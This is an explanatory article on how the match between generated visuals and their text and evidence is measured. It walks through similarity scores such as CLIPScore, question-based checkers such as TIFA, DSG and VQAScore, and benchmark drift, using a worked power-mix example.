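# Consistency between generated images and text: how it is measured and why unsupported visuals arise

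## What it means for a visual to match its text and its evidence

Consistency between generated images and text is the extent to which the visuals in a machine-written document match its text and the facts on which both are based. A visual is any picture, diagram, chart or retrieved figure that a system generates or inserts. Consistency matters most in interleaved generation, where a system produces a single output that alternates between text and visuals, such as a repair manual or a market report with charts. Checking such output is harder than producing it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for scientific work, found that these tools often produce plausible results faster than they can verify them.

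### One paragraph, four visuals

Take an invented country, and a paragraph that a system has written from the annual report of the company that runs the electricity grid:

> In 2025 wind supplied 40% of the country's electricity, up from 25% in 2020. Gas fell from 42% to 30% over the same period, which made wind the largest source.

The system could put any of these under it:

- The **five-source chart** plots wind, gas, hydropower, coal and solar for 2020 and 2025. Every number stands in the grid company's report.
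- The **statistics-office chart** has gas at 38% and wind at 36% in 2025. These numbers are genuine too. The national statistics office counts the gas plants that factories run for their own use, and the grid company leaves them out.
- The **monthly chart** gives the wind share for each month of 2025. The twelve bars average about 40% and rise in winter, as most readers would expect. No source contains them. The model made them up.
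- The **wind-farm picture** has white turbines on a green hill and looks like a stock photograph.

Three relations distinguish these cases. *Text agreement* means that the visual matches the surrounding text's description of it. *Evidence support* means that a checker can trace the visual's claims to a source or to established fact. *Contribution* means that the visual adds something to the argument that the text alone does not provide.

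| Visual | Text agreement | Evidence support | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-source chart | Yes | Yes | Yes: coal almost disappears, which the paragraph omits |
| Statistics-office chart | No: gas leads | Yes | Not while the paragraph ignores the discrepancy |
| Monthly chart | Yes | No | Yes: it adds a seasonal pattern |
| Wind-farm picture | Loosely | Asserts almost nothing | No |

The monthly chart fits the paragraph and tells the reader something new, so anyone who checks it only against the text will accept it. Contribution concerns the role a visual plays, so an invented chart like this one can contribute, and it can mislead more than a decorative picture does. The statistics-office chart has the opposite problem. Anyone who checks it only against sources will accept it, but readers see wind in the lead in the text and gas in the lead in the chart below. One sentence explaining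 the two ways of counting would fix this. A chart with only two bars, for 25% and 40%, would have agreement and support but contribute almost nothing.

A *weakly grounded visual* looks plausible but lacks evidence support, contribution or both. The monthly chart and the wind-farm picture are both weakly grounded, for different reasons.

### What counts as evidence

How much evidence a visual needs depends on what it asserts, and charts assert the most. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, treat each plotted value as a separate claim. Their standard, numerical fidelity, requires every value to rest on quantitative evidence that the system has retrieved, and to keep the meaning and scope it had in the source. Their audit therefore checks the measure, unit, entity and period as well as the number. If the statistics-office chart were titled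 "Electricity supplied through the grid", its 38% for gas would fail, because the real number would describe the wrong quantity.

For a diagram of how something works, the evidence is the mechanism itself. *FactVerse* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for factual consistency, represents a mechanism as a graph in which the nodes are parts and directed arrows show what causes or feeds what. A drawing of a hydroelectric station with every part in place is still wrong if the water runs uphill from turbine to reservoir. A diagram of a research method is likewise checked against the description of the method.

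Step-by-step pictures must be in the right order, and each must show the result of all the earlier steps. Shan and colleagues give the example of first aid for choking. A model drew a rescuer with fists on the victim's breastbone, but the manoeuvre requires them on the abdomen, below the ribs. The model also wrote instructions to place the fists "against the position shown in the picture". The text and picture therefore agree, but a reader who follows them will place their fists in the wrong position.

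The visible details in an illustration of a real person or place need evidence to support them. Another of the benchmark's tasks, for example, is to show the Brandenburg Gate as seen through the Berlin Wall in 1961, and what counts as correct depends on the date. An illustration for a fictional story has no such standard, because there are no facts outside the story for it to get wrong. Shan and colleagues similarly note that benchmarks built on story generation tolerate ambiguity and offer no factual standard. The picture should still match the text, so if the heroine wears a red coat in the story, she should wear one in the picture.

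Retrieved figures can mislead even when they are authentic. Yue and colleagues contrast them with charts because a retrieved image mainly supplies illustrative context. This is true of the wind-farm picture if it has no caption. But if a caption names an actual wind farm, readers will take the picture to show that place, so the evidence has to include where the photograph came from and what it shows. *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models* (Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes "out-of-context" disinformation, in which someone puts an unaltered photograph in a misleading setting so that it seems to support a false claim.

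### Three kinds of generating system

A *unified model* reads and produces both text and images within one network. Emu3 and Show-o are examples.

A *composite system* divides the labour: a language model writes the text along with prompts, short descriptions that a separate image generator turns into pictures. *Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation* (2024) reports good coherence between text and image for such pipelines, since the prompts generally fit the text and go straight to the generator. But the generator cannot take earlier images as input, so nothing inside it keeps a machine looking the same from one step to the next. (Some systems in this family pass internal features between the two models instead of written prompts.)

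A *tool-using agent* can search, run code and call image tools before and while it writes. A *deep research system* is a tool-using agent that searches the web and writes a long report with sources. In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an agent with one component that searches for images and checks their relevance using visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Another component looks up data, then writes and runs plotting code. The agent keeps the source web addresses for both the images and the plots.

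With these records, an auditor can check whether evidence supports a chart by tracing the coded chart to its data and the data to a web page. When a unified model generates a chart directly as pixels, there are no such records unless the system stores them separately, so the auditor has to read the values off the image and search for a source.

### Why a picture need not repeat its text

Older research on pictures and text gives good reasons not to define a match by how much of the text appears in the picture.

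Textbook researchers have long sorted pictures by function. The psychologist Joel Levin proposed five functions in 1981, which Carney and Levin (2002) restated in *Pictorial illustrations still improve students' learning from text*. Decorational pictures have little or nothing to do with the text, and representational ones mirror part or all of it. Organizational pictures give the content a structure, interpretational ones clarify difficult passages, and transformational ones help the reader remember. *A Generative Theory of Textbook Design* (Mayer, Steinhoff and colleagues, 1995) cites a count in which 85% of the illustrations in sixth-grade science textbooks were either decorational, like a boy on a bicycle in a passage about tyre pumps, or representational, like an unlabelled rocket in a text on flight. Pictures like the wind-farm one are therefore not new, and Ma and colleagues found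 that current report systems also frequently favour decorative visuals over evidential ones.

Such counts depend heavily on how the coder defines each category. *An Investigation into Illustrations in English Course Books in a Turkish Context* (Basal, Celen and colleagues, 2016) applied Levin's scheme to 1,030 pictures and classed 84 of them, about 8%, as decorational and 863 as representational. It also cites an earlier study of business-English textbooks that put the decorative share at 73%, but that study counted a picture as instructional only if written instructions told students how to use it. Automatic scores of a picture's contribution also depend on how contribution is defined.

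Repeating some of a text's wording alongside a picture can also help beginners learn from it. Mayer and colleagues had college students read a 600-word passage on how lightning forms. Some students saw five illustrations beside the matching paragraphs, with captions and labels that repeated wording from the text; others saw the same illustrations afterwards on a separate sheet, without any words. Among students with little knowledge of weather, the first group averaged 4.21 correct solutions on problems about lightning, and the second averaged 2.36. Students who already knew some meteorology did not benefit from the first arrangement. In a further experiment, the benefit came from the captions and labels rather than the placement. The groups were small (14 students each), and because everyone saw pictures, the comparison tests how to tie a picture to its text, not whether to include one.

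Some current scoring fits poorly with this. *A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* (2025) introduces a judge model (a model that scores outputs in place of a person) with a measure called image-text synergy. The measure rewards text and images that complement each other and penalizes redundancy, such as text that only describes the image. It is close to measuring contribution, and it would rightly mark down the two-bar chart. Applied strictly, it might also mark down captions that help beginners.

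Research on meaning separates overlap from agreement more sharply. Otto and Anand (2019), in *Understanding, Categorizing and Predicting Semantic Image-Text Relations*, and their co-workers drew on a tradition that goes back to the critic Roland Barthes and described each image-text pair with three quantities:

- *Cross-modal mutual information* records whether image and text share any people, objects or concepts (0 or 1).
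- *Semantic correlation* records whether their meanings contradict each other, have no connection, or cohere (−1, 0 or 1).
- *Status* records whether the image serves the text, the text serves the image, or both carry equal weight.

Eight of the 18 possible combinations were kept as meaningful. Suppose a text describes a tall man in a red sweater and the picture shows a small man in a blue shirt. They overlap because they share the concept "man", but they contradict each other. In many advertisements and comics, the image and words have no object in common but together make a point that neither could make alone. A measure of overlap would therefore accept the contradictory picture and reject a good advertisement. *Integrating Text and Image* (2019), a study of Instagram posts, similarly notes that no continuous scale of overlap can capture the pairs it classes as "transcendent", in which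 the image or the caption expands on the other's meaning.

In *Categorizing and Inferring the Relationship between the Text and Image*, Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2019) sorted Twitter posts into four classes. *Image-Text Relation Prediction for Multilingual Tweets* (2025) explains that these classes come from two yes-or-no questions, whether the text appears in the image and whether the image adds to the meaning of the text. *Annotations for Exploring Food Tweets From Multiple Aspects* (2024) applies the questions to 800 tweets with pictures. In about half, the text described the picture and the picture added meaning. In around 9%, the picture added meaning but the text did not describe it, as when a tweet gives the supposed thoughts of an angry-looking cat in the picture. In 6%, the text did not describe the picture and the picture added nothing. Although research reports are very different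 from food tweets, the same two questions apply to them directly and correspond roughly to text agreement and contribution. Neither question tests whether the text or image is true.

News research comes closer to that. Müller-Budack, Theiner and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency*, built a system that extracts the people, places and events that an article names, collects reference photographs of each from the web, and compares them with the article's own photo. For people the score is

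$$\text{CMPS} = \max_{v,\,p}\; \cos(F_v, \hat{F}_p)$$

where $F_v$ is a numerical description of face $v$ in the photo, $\hat{F}_p$ is the typical description of named person $p$ in the reference photographs, and the cosine measures how similar the two are. The researchers chose the maximum over the average deliberately. Articles that mention people at all name about four of them, and the photo may show one. An average would punish the photo for everyone it leaves out.

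A photo can seem to match a whole article because it shows one correct face. Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore asked a vision-language model separately whether each person, place and event in the article was visible in the photo. Giving the model reference images from the web improved its answers for people and events. But a "yes" establishes only who or what the photo shows, so the article may still be wrong about what happened.

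The distinction between omission and contradiction carries over to generated documents. The five-source chart can leave out half the paragraph and add coal, hydropower and solar, but it shouldn't put gas ahead of wind without explanation. A visual's fit with its text and its support from the evidence also need separate scores. Ma and colleagues rate how well a figure fits its context and adds to it, and separately rate how consistent a chart is with its cited sources. Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial system, scored 63.41 out of 100 on the first measure and 8.35 on the second.

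### How researchers compare judges

Every automatic test of these relations needs a test of its own, usually against human verdicts.

When a checker flags cases, **precision** is the share of its flags that are right, and **recall** is the share of true cases it finds. Otto and Anand's classifier labelled 71 image-text pairs as uncorrelated and was right about 67, a precision of 94.4%. But the test set held 149 uncorrelated pairs, so recall was only 45.0%. A chart checker with those figures would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss more than half of the bad charts.

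**Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement between two judges for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Basal and colleagues' four coders agreed on 83% of their pictures, which sounds high until one remembers that 84% of the pictures fell into a single class. Two coders who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 71% of the time. If two coders had reached the 83%, kappa would be about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. (Four people all agree by luck less often than two, so the study itself probably deserves a better figure.)

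**Rank correlation** compares two orderings, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. In Spearman's version, with $n$ items and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of item $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose people rank the visuals for the power-mix paragraph in this order: five-source chart, monthly chart, statistics-office chart, wind-farm picture. If an automatic score swaps the top two, its correlation with the human ranking is still 0.8, even though the monthly chart it ranks first is invented.

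**Pairwise agreement** is how often two judges prefer the same output from a pair. Four visuals make six pairs, and in this example the people and the automatic score agree on five, or 83%. Guessing would give 50% if ties aren't allowed. If they are, the agreement rate depends on whether researchers count or drop them, so percentages from two studies may not be comparable.

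## Similarity scores between an image and a text

The automatic test of whether an image matches a text that needs the least computation is a single similarity score. The best known is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) introduced to grade photo captions. Researchers now also use it to grade images generated from text. CLIPScore needs no correct answer for comparison, and one consumer graphics card can score about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute.

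### From an image and a text to one number

CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a *dual encoder*: two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that work independently. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million image-text pairs. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, the calculation goes like this:

1. The image shrinks to 224 by 224 pixels, and the image encoder turns it into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers.
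2. The text splits into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the text encoder turns them into another vector of 512 numbers.
3. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Any negative cosine becomes zero, and the result is multiplied by 2.5.

For a caption vector $c$ and an image vector $v$,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

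Suppose each vector has three numbers instead of 512. The wind-farm picture has the vector (3, 4, 0), and the caption "white turbines on a green hill" has (−1, 2, 2). Multiplying them position by position and adding gives −3 + 8 + 0 = 5. The vectors have lengths 5 and 3, so the cosine is 5/15, or 0.33, and the CLIPScore is 0.83. If the caption "a bowl of noodles" has the vector (2, −1, 2), its cosine is 2/15, or 0.13, and its CLIPScore is 0.33.

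The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, even for good captions, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. The factor suits only the CLIP version they used. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the score's formal upper limit as 2.5, which no real pair comes near.

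Why are the cosines so low? In training, CLIP receives a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and has to pick the right caption for each image. The probability it gives to the right caption for image $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature, which ends up at about 0.01. At that temperature, a caption whose cosine is just 0.05 higher than a rival's is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. The right caption therefore needs only a small lead. Adding the same amount to every cosine also leaves $P_i$ unchanged, so this objective fixes the order of the captions but not the cosine that a good match should have.

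For ordinary photographs, similarity scores often rank a correct caption above an incorrect one. Hessel and colleagues compared each of 32,000 captions with a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption 87.2% of the time.

### Long texts and small details

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or three to four sentences according to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026). Text beyond that limit doesn't affect the score. *Long-CLIP* (2024) puts the effective length at only about 20 tokens. That is roughly the first sentence of the power-mix paragraph, so a chart that got gas wrong might score only slightly lower. One way around the limit is to score keywords instead of whole passages, as the FactVerse benchmark does.

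Another approach is to build an encoder for longer texts. The *Long-CLIP* encoder accepts 248 tokens, but Lavoie and colleagues found that it still relies heavily on the opening sentence. When they used it to find images from long descriptions, its success rate fell by 9.7% if they swapped the first and fourth sentences, and by 17.1% if they deleted the first. The swap is a better test of sensitivity to order, because deleting a sentence also removes information. They trace the problem to the training captions, which typically open with a one-sentence summary that is enough to identify most images. They trained their own encoder, DeBias-CLIP, without that summary, and it is less sensitive to order. Reliance on the opening sentence is a problem for reports because their paragraphs rarely open by summarizing the picture below.

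Image resolution also limits these scores, because the axis numbers on a typical chart are hard or impossible to read at 224 by 224 pixels.

Even when everything fits, CLIP is weak on details. The other captions in a training batch mostly describe different scenes, so recognizing the main objects is usually enough to pick the right caption. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image generators, notes that similarity metrics often struggle with spatial relations, local defects and attribute binding, meaning which property belongs to which object. For example, "a red cube and a blue ball" contains the same words as "a blue cube and a red ball". Swapping "wind" and "gas" in the power-mix paragraph likewise reverses its message without changing its vocabulary. CLIP is probably weak on counts for the same reason, since three turbines and four turbines are the same kind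 of object. For such details, *WeGenBench* instead uses a list of yes-or-no questions about the image.

### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this the *modality gap* and gave two causes. Each encoder confines its output to a narrow cone even before training, and training then keeps the two cones apart.

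Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, showed that training can create the gap even when the two sets of vectors overlap at the start. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits, with no text involved. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of vectors separated almost immediately. The training objective rewards low similarity between mismatched pairs, and in image-text training, moving all the images away from all the texts is one way to lower that similarity.

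The gap helps explain why well-matched pairs have low cosine similarities, but it affects rankings less, because all the captions competing for an image lie on the same side of it. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), most attempts to remove the gap from trained encoders made them worse at matching images with texts. Mager and colleagues instead changed the training, which narrowed the gap and left retrieval about as good as before.

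### Ranking and calibration

A score can rank pairs correctly and still not tell an editor whether 0.7 is good enough. In September 2026, Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image–Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the Congruency Score, which converts a cosine $s$ into a value between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CS} = \sigma(\alpha s + \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

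Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score rises and $\beta$ shifts the point at which it passes one half. With the made-up values $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = -7.5$, the cosines from the wind-farm example become 0.92 for the turbine caption and 0.03 for the noodle caption. Gambetti and Han fitted the two values on matched pairs and on the mismatched pairs that looked most similar, without human ratings. If $\alpha$ is positive, the formula doesn't change the order of the pairs.

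A fuller version first passes both vectors through a trained linear map. It was tested with four encoders on DOCCI, a set of 15,000 photographs with descriptions of about 134 words. The table shows one of the three training settings. The gap is the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, and retrieval is the share of images for which the right description ranked first.

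| Encoder | Token limit | Gap before and after | Retrieval before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JinaCLIP | 8,192 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 78.8% → 75.9% |
| LongCLIP | 248 | 1.14 → 0.02 | 66.5% → 76.0% |
| CLIP | 77 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 65.8% → 59.0% |
| SigLIP | 64 | 0.89 → 0.01 | 74.5% → 65.5% |

The gap almost vanished in every case, but retrieval improved for only one encoder. Before the map, SigLIP, with the shortest limit, also beat LongCLIP, so a longer limit does not by itself produce better matching. (The map was trained to separate matched from mismatched pairs, and the smaller gap was a side effect, so this is not a clean test of what the gap does.)

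Gambetti and Han compared average human ratings with CLIPScore and with scores based on JinaCLIP. They used 25 items: ten photographs with their own descriptions, ten with random wrong ones, and five with descriptions that a language model had partly altered. Sixty people in the United States rated how well each photograph supported its description, and about 51 valid ratings per item remained after attention checks.

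CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ratings, but was off by an average of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. JinaCLIP's raw cosine did about as well, with a correlation of 0.92 and an average error of 0.32. Applying the formula to that cosine cut the average error to 0.08 but raised the correlation only to 0.93, so nearly all the gain came from the change of scale. Some of CLIPScore's error may come from how it was computed, because the study's fitted line matches a perfect human rating to a CLIPScore of about 0.30, which is typical of a cosine before it is multiplied by 2.5.

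Twenty-five items can't establish much more than this. The 51 ratings make each item's average more precise, but they don't add items. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 from 25 items could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.96, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 means little. The mix of items also makes high correlations easy to get. If people rated the matched descriptions 1, the altered ones 0.5 and the random ones 0, a score that gave 1 to all fifteen matched and altered items and 0 to the random ones would still have a correlation of 0.91, despite missing every alteration. Yet altered descriptions matter most in a report, where a picture is more often partly wrong than unrelated to the text.

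The same problem affects the study's case for the linear map. The map lowered the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.82, but Gambetti and Han credit it with removing a systematic offset in two of its three settings, which would help anyone who applies a fixed cutoff. Without the map, the estimated offset was −0.21 and statistically significant. In one of the two settings where the map supposedly removed the offset, the estimate was larger, at −0.31, and missed significance only because its standard error was three times as large. Gambetti and Han call the human evidence exploratory, and it covers only one of the four encoders for the new score.

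### When the meaning stays the same

A reliable score should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLIPScore and four other metrics, including a judge model based on GPT-5. The study used photographs with one main object and simple captions such as "There is a bed", then changed either the photograph or the wording. Three people checked each of 480 pairs of versions, and a majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of the pairs.

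Turning the photograph upside down still raised the scores by about 6–8%, and moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by about 7–9%. Adding "expensive" to the caption lowered CLIPScore by about 6%, which could be defended because a photograph rarely proves that a bed is expensive. Adding "cheap" raised it by 2%. "African" lowered it by about 7% and "American" raised it by about 1%, although the photographs supported neither word. The other metrics, including the judge model, shifted in the same directions but often by less.

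Shifts of this size can change which system scores higher. For two captioning systems only 0.7% apart on average, moving the object reversed their CLIPScore ranking in about 36% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts each item's measured sensitivity. It roughly halves the shifts, but works only for the kinds of change that someone has tested. The spatial tests also don't apply to charts, because position has meaning there and flipping a line upside down makes a fall look like a rise.

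Wording also complicates comparisons between datasets. *S1-MMAlign* (2026), which presents a dataset of scientific figures, reports that the average CLIP score rose by 18.21% after the captions were rewritten, and interprets this as better alignment. The new captions may well be better, but the images had not changed, and the score can't distinguish more accurate captions from ones that are just phrased in a way that CLIP scores higher.

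### Nine metrics that rarely agree

Metrics that measure the same thing should at least rank images similarly. Koroglu, Jeanneret and colleagues (2026) checked this in *JoLT* while testing their system of the same name, which generates very detailed images. They scored 1,600 images with nine metrics of how well an image matches its prompt, and computed the rank correlation for every pair of metrics.

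The average correlation between metrics was 0.245. The strongest correlations were within families. Two versions of DSG, which scores an image using separate questions about it, correlated at 0.88, and two versions of CLIPScore with different encoders correlated at 0.61. No pair from different families exceeded 0.48. The metrics might agree more on simpler prompts, since these prompts combine at least four unrelated things in one scene and sometimes exceed CLIP's 77-token limit. But 0.61 is low for two versions of the same method, and a developer who changes only the encoder could get a noticeably different ranking.

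The human comparison is more informative than agreement between metrics, because metrics can agree and still be wrong. People judged JoLT's image the better match to the prompt in 69% of comparisons with SEGA, a rival system, but both versions of CLIPScore gave SEGA the higher average.

### What a similarity score can still do

CLIPScore is good at catching unrelated images. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of human-written captions for a photograph. It picked the correct caption 99.3% of the time when the other was wrong, but matched the human majority's preference only 56.5% of the time when both were correct. A system could therefore run CLIPScore on every image in a long report and send the lowest-scoring ones to a person or a slower test. The cutoff has to be based on examples of the same kind of document, scored with the same encoder.

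CLIPScore is a poor guide to how much a picture adds to its text. When people compared a literal caption with a livelier one written to engage the reader, they found the livelier one more engaging 65% of the time, but the literal one had the higher CLIPScore 80% of the time. A system tuned to raise the score would tend to produce pictures that repeat the text.

CLIPScore cannot measure evidence support at all. Hessel and colleagues encountered this limit with news photographs, where CLIPScore matched human choices between two captions only 65% of the time. Metrics that compare wording with the published caption reached 91% and 93%, though they had an advantage because people were choosing whichever caption was closer to the published one. But CLIPScore's most common failure involved captions that nobody could verify from the image alone. For a photograph of a room, it scored "The dining room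 at Elle Decor" higher, while people chose a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, whose house tour was the reason for the picture.

A better encoder would not fix this, because the calculation uses only the image and the text. If the grid company withdrew its annual report and published different figures, the five-source chart would no longer be supported, but its CLIPScore would stay the same.

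## Checking an image one question at a time

A low similarity score doesn't show which detail of an image is wrong. Question-based checking gives a result for each detail. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are statements too small to divide further, and writes a question with an expected answer for each. A visual question answering (VQA) model then answers the questions from the image, and a formula combines the answers into a score. For "three white turbines on a green hill", the questions might be:

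1. Are there turbines?
2. Are there three of them?
3. Are they white?
4. Is there a hill?
5. Is the hill green?
6. Are the turbines on the hill?

The expected answer is yes each time. A picture with four turbines fails only question 2, so an editor knows what to fix.

### TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, gave the procedure much of its present form. Their system shows the language model GPT-3 fifteen worked examples and then a text such as "A photo of three dogs". GPT-3 picks out the elements ("photo", "three", "dogs") and writes two questions about each. For "three", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with a choice of answers. A second language model answers the same questions from the text alone, and the system discards any question on which the two disagree. When the researchers checked 1,000 of the remaining questions,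 they found only seven unreasonable ones. (The filter removes bad questions, but it can't add missing ones.)

The TIFA score is the share of questions that the VQA model answers as expected. It had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found several faults in such lists of questions about an image. If the answer to "is there a blue motorcycle?" is no, the motorcycle may be missing, or it may be present but red. Asking both "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" counts one fact twice. VQA models also give contradictory answers, such as "no" to "is there a motorcycle?" and then "yes" to "is the motorcycle blue?"

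DSG checks one fact at a time and records which questions depend on others. In the turbine list, questions 2, 3 and 6 depend on question 1, so the system skips them if there are no turbines. On 30 prompts that experts checked by hand, 96.5% of DSG's questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. 97.5% of DSG's questions didn't duplicate another, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

The answers were much less reliable than the questions. The best VQA model in the study gave the same answer as people 73.8% of the time overall and 67.4% of the time for counts. For lettering inside the image, it matched people only 13.7% of the time, far worse than a coin toss, because it almost always said yes if the image contained any text at all. The model's answers gave three image generators scores of 80–84%, while people's answers gave them 59–66%. VQA models have improved a lot since 2023,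 but the below-average results for counts and lettering matter because charts and diagrams depend on these most.

### One question about the whole text

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaced the list of questions with a single question, "Does this figure show '{text}'?" Its metric, VQAScore, is the probability that the VQA model assigns to "Yes".

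Some researchers argue that splitting a text into separate questions can destroy its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG produced questions such as "is the someone talking on the phone?". An image could pass separate questions about a phone, an angry person and a happy person even if the angry person is the one sitting.

Each item in the Winoground benchmark has two images and two captions that differ mainly in word order, and a method gets full credit only if it matches them correctly in both directions. With LLaVA-1.5 as the VQA model for every method, VQAScore got full credit on 29.8% of items. TIFA and DSG each did so on 15.5%, slightly below the 16.7% expected from guessing, while people did so on 85.5%.

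Some of VQAScore's advantage probably comes from using probabilities. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 80% of the DSG questions whose correct answer was no. A model with that bias can still give "Yes" a lower probability for the wrong image than for the right one, a difference that yes-or-no answers don't record. However, like CLIPScore, VQAScore gives only one number and doesn't show which detail failed to match.

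Newer models have improved both methods. In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026) had five open models score 800 images both ways. For four of the five, the single question had a higher rank correlation with human ratings. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 0.75 with the single question and 0.66 with the list, compared with 0.57 for DSG with its original VQA model. But all the images came from generators released in 2022 or earlier, so the study doesn't measure how well either method works on images from current generators.

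### Why an older benchmark drifted

GenEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, shows what can happen when image generators change but the evaluation method stays the same. It checks images with an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and uses CLIP to identify colours. When it was released, its results matched human judgement on 83% of images.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human annotations of images from eight generators. GenEval's scores for the two oldest generators were within about three percentage points of the human scores. For the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 17.7 points below the human score (75.4% versus 93.1%). GenEval also ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people ranked it first.

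Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift*. For example, the detector found no table in a 2025 model's picture of a dining table. Dining tables in COCO photographs usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. Drift also hid that GenEval had become too easy. Six of the generators also received more detailed versions of the prompts, and for four of these, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images.

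The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten atoms each, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven. Human raters judged that the best generator got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the complete prompts.

Its scoring method, *Soft-TIFA*, uses one question per atom, as DSG does, and records the probability of the expected answer, as VQAScore does. The same templates produce the prompts and the questions, so every atom has a question. Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

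This seems to conflict with the result from Chen and colleagues, where the single question usually did better. But they scored each answer in their question lists as either right or wrong. GenEval 2's prompts are also built from separate parts, which makes them easy to split. The power-mix paragraph, which compares two sources across two years, is harder to split without losing some of its meaning.

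Soft-TIFA may also become less accurate as image generators change. Kamath and colleagues tried VQA models from three dates and found that VQAScore became less accurate on generators released after its VQA model. Soft-TIFA declined less, but they warn that larger changes in the images could affect it in the same way.

### Combining the answers

The choice of formula can decide whether an image passes. Suppose that a list has five questions, and the VQA model gives the expected answer a probability of 0.95 four times and 0.05 once. Soft-TIFA can use either of two averages:

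$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{4 \times 0.95 + 0.05}{5} = 0.77$$

$$\text{geometric mean} = (0.95^4 \times 0.05)^{1/5} \approx 0.53$$

A stricter rule requires every answer to pass, for example by having a probability above one half. Under that rule, the score is 0.

If the image is a first-aid picture for choking, the four good answers might confirm the rescuer, the victim, their positions and the clenched fists, while the bad one shows that the fists are wrongly placed on the breastbone. Accepting the image on a score of 0.77 would be dangerous, so a safety instruction needs the all-must-pass rule. If the image is a wind farm at dusk meant to set a mood, and only a flock of birds is missing, 0.77 is about right.

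A single failure lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, but the effect shrinks as the number of answers grows. With nine answers at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the geometric mean is still 0.71. This may be one reason Soft-TIFA's geometric mean for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 44.6%, while people judged only 31.0% of the model's images fully correct.

The all-must-pass rule can reject many correct images. If a VQA model wrongly rejects 5% of correct details, and these errors are independent, a perfect image with ten questions passes only about 60% of the time. These false rejections are tolerable for safety instructions if a person reviews the rejected images.

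### Facts the prompt leaves out

All these lists cover only what is in the text. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) extended them to facts that are not stated in the prompt. For example, a picture for the prompt "a convex lens converges parallel light rays" has to be consistent with the laws of optics.

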